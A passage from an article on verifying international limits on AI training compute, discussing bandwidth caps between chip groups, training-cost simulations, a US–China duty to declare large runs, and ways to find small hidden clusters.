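Scher and Thiergart thought it more promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could exchange data freely, but the connection out of the group would carry only enough data to answer users' questions. One such group would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The choice of limit matters because developers have learned to train over slow connections. In Rahman's later simulations with groups of 16 chips, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP costs $31 million at 100 megabits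 a second and $2.8 billion at 10. Engineers from both countries could test what the limit should be without revealing anything about their own models.

Each improvement also has a drawback. An article in *War on the Rocks* considers a US–China duty to declare large training runs in advance and argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Meters precise enough to detect 2,400 chips might also reveal how a laboratory trains its lawful models. Khariton made much the same complaint about the detector on the *Slava*, and even governments with nothing to hide will raise it.

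Instruments in registered data centres would not detect the small groups of chips Rahman describes, which could sit in ordinary buildings on ordinary broadband. To find them, Rahman recommends a register of chips, inspections at short notice, conventional intelligence work and whistleblowers.
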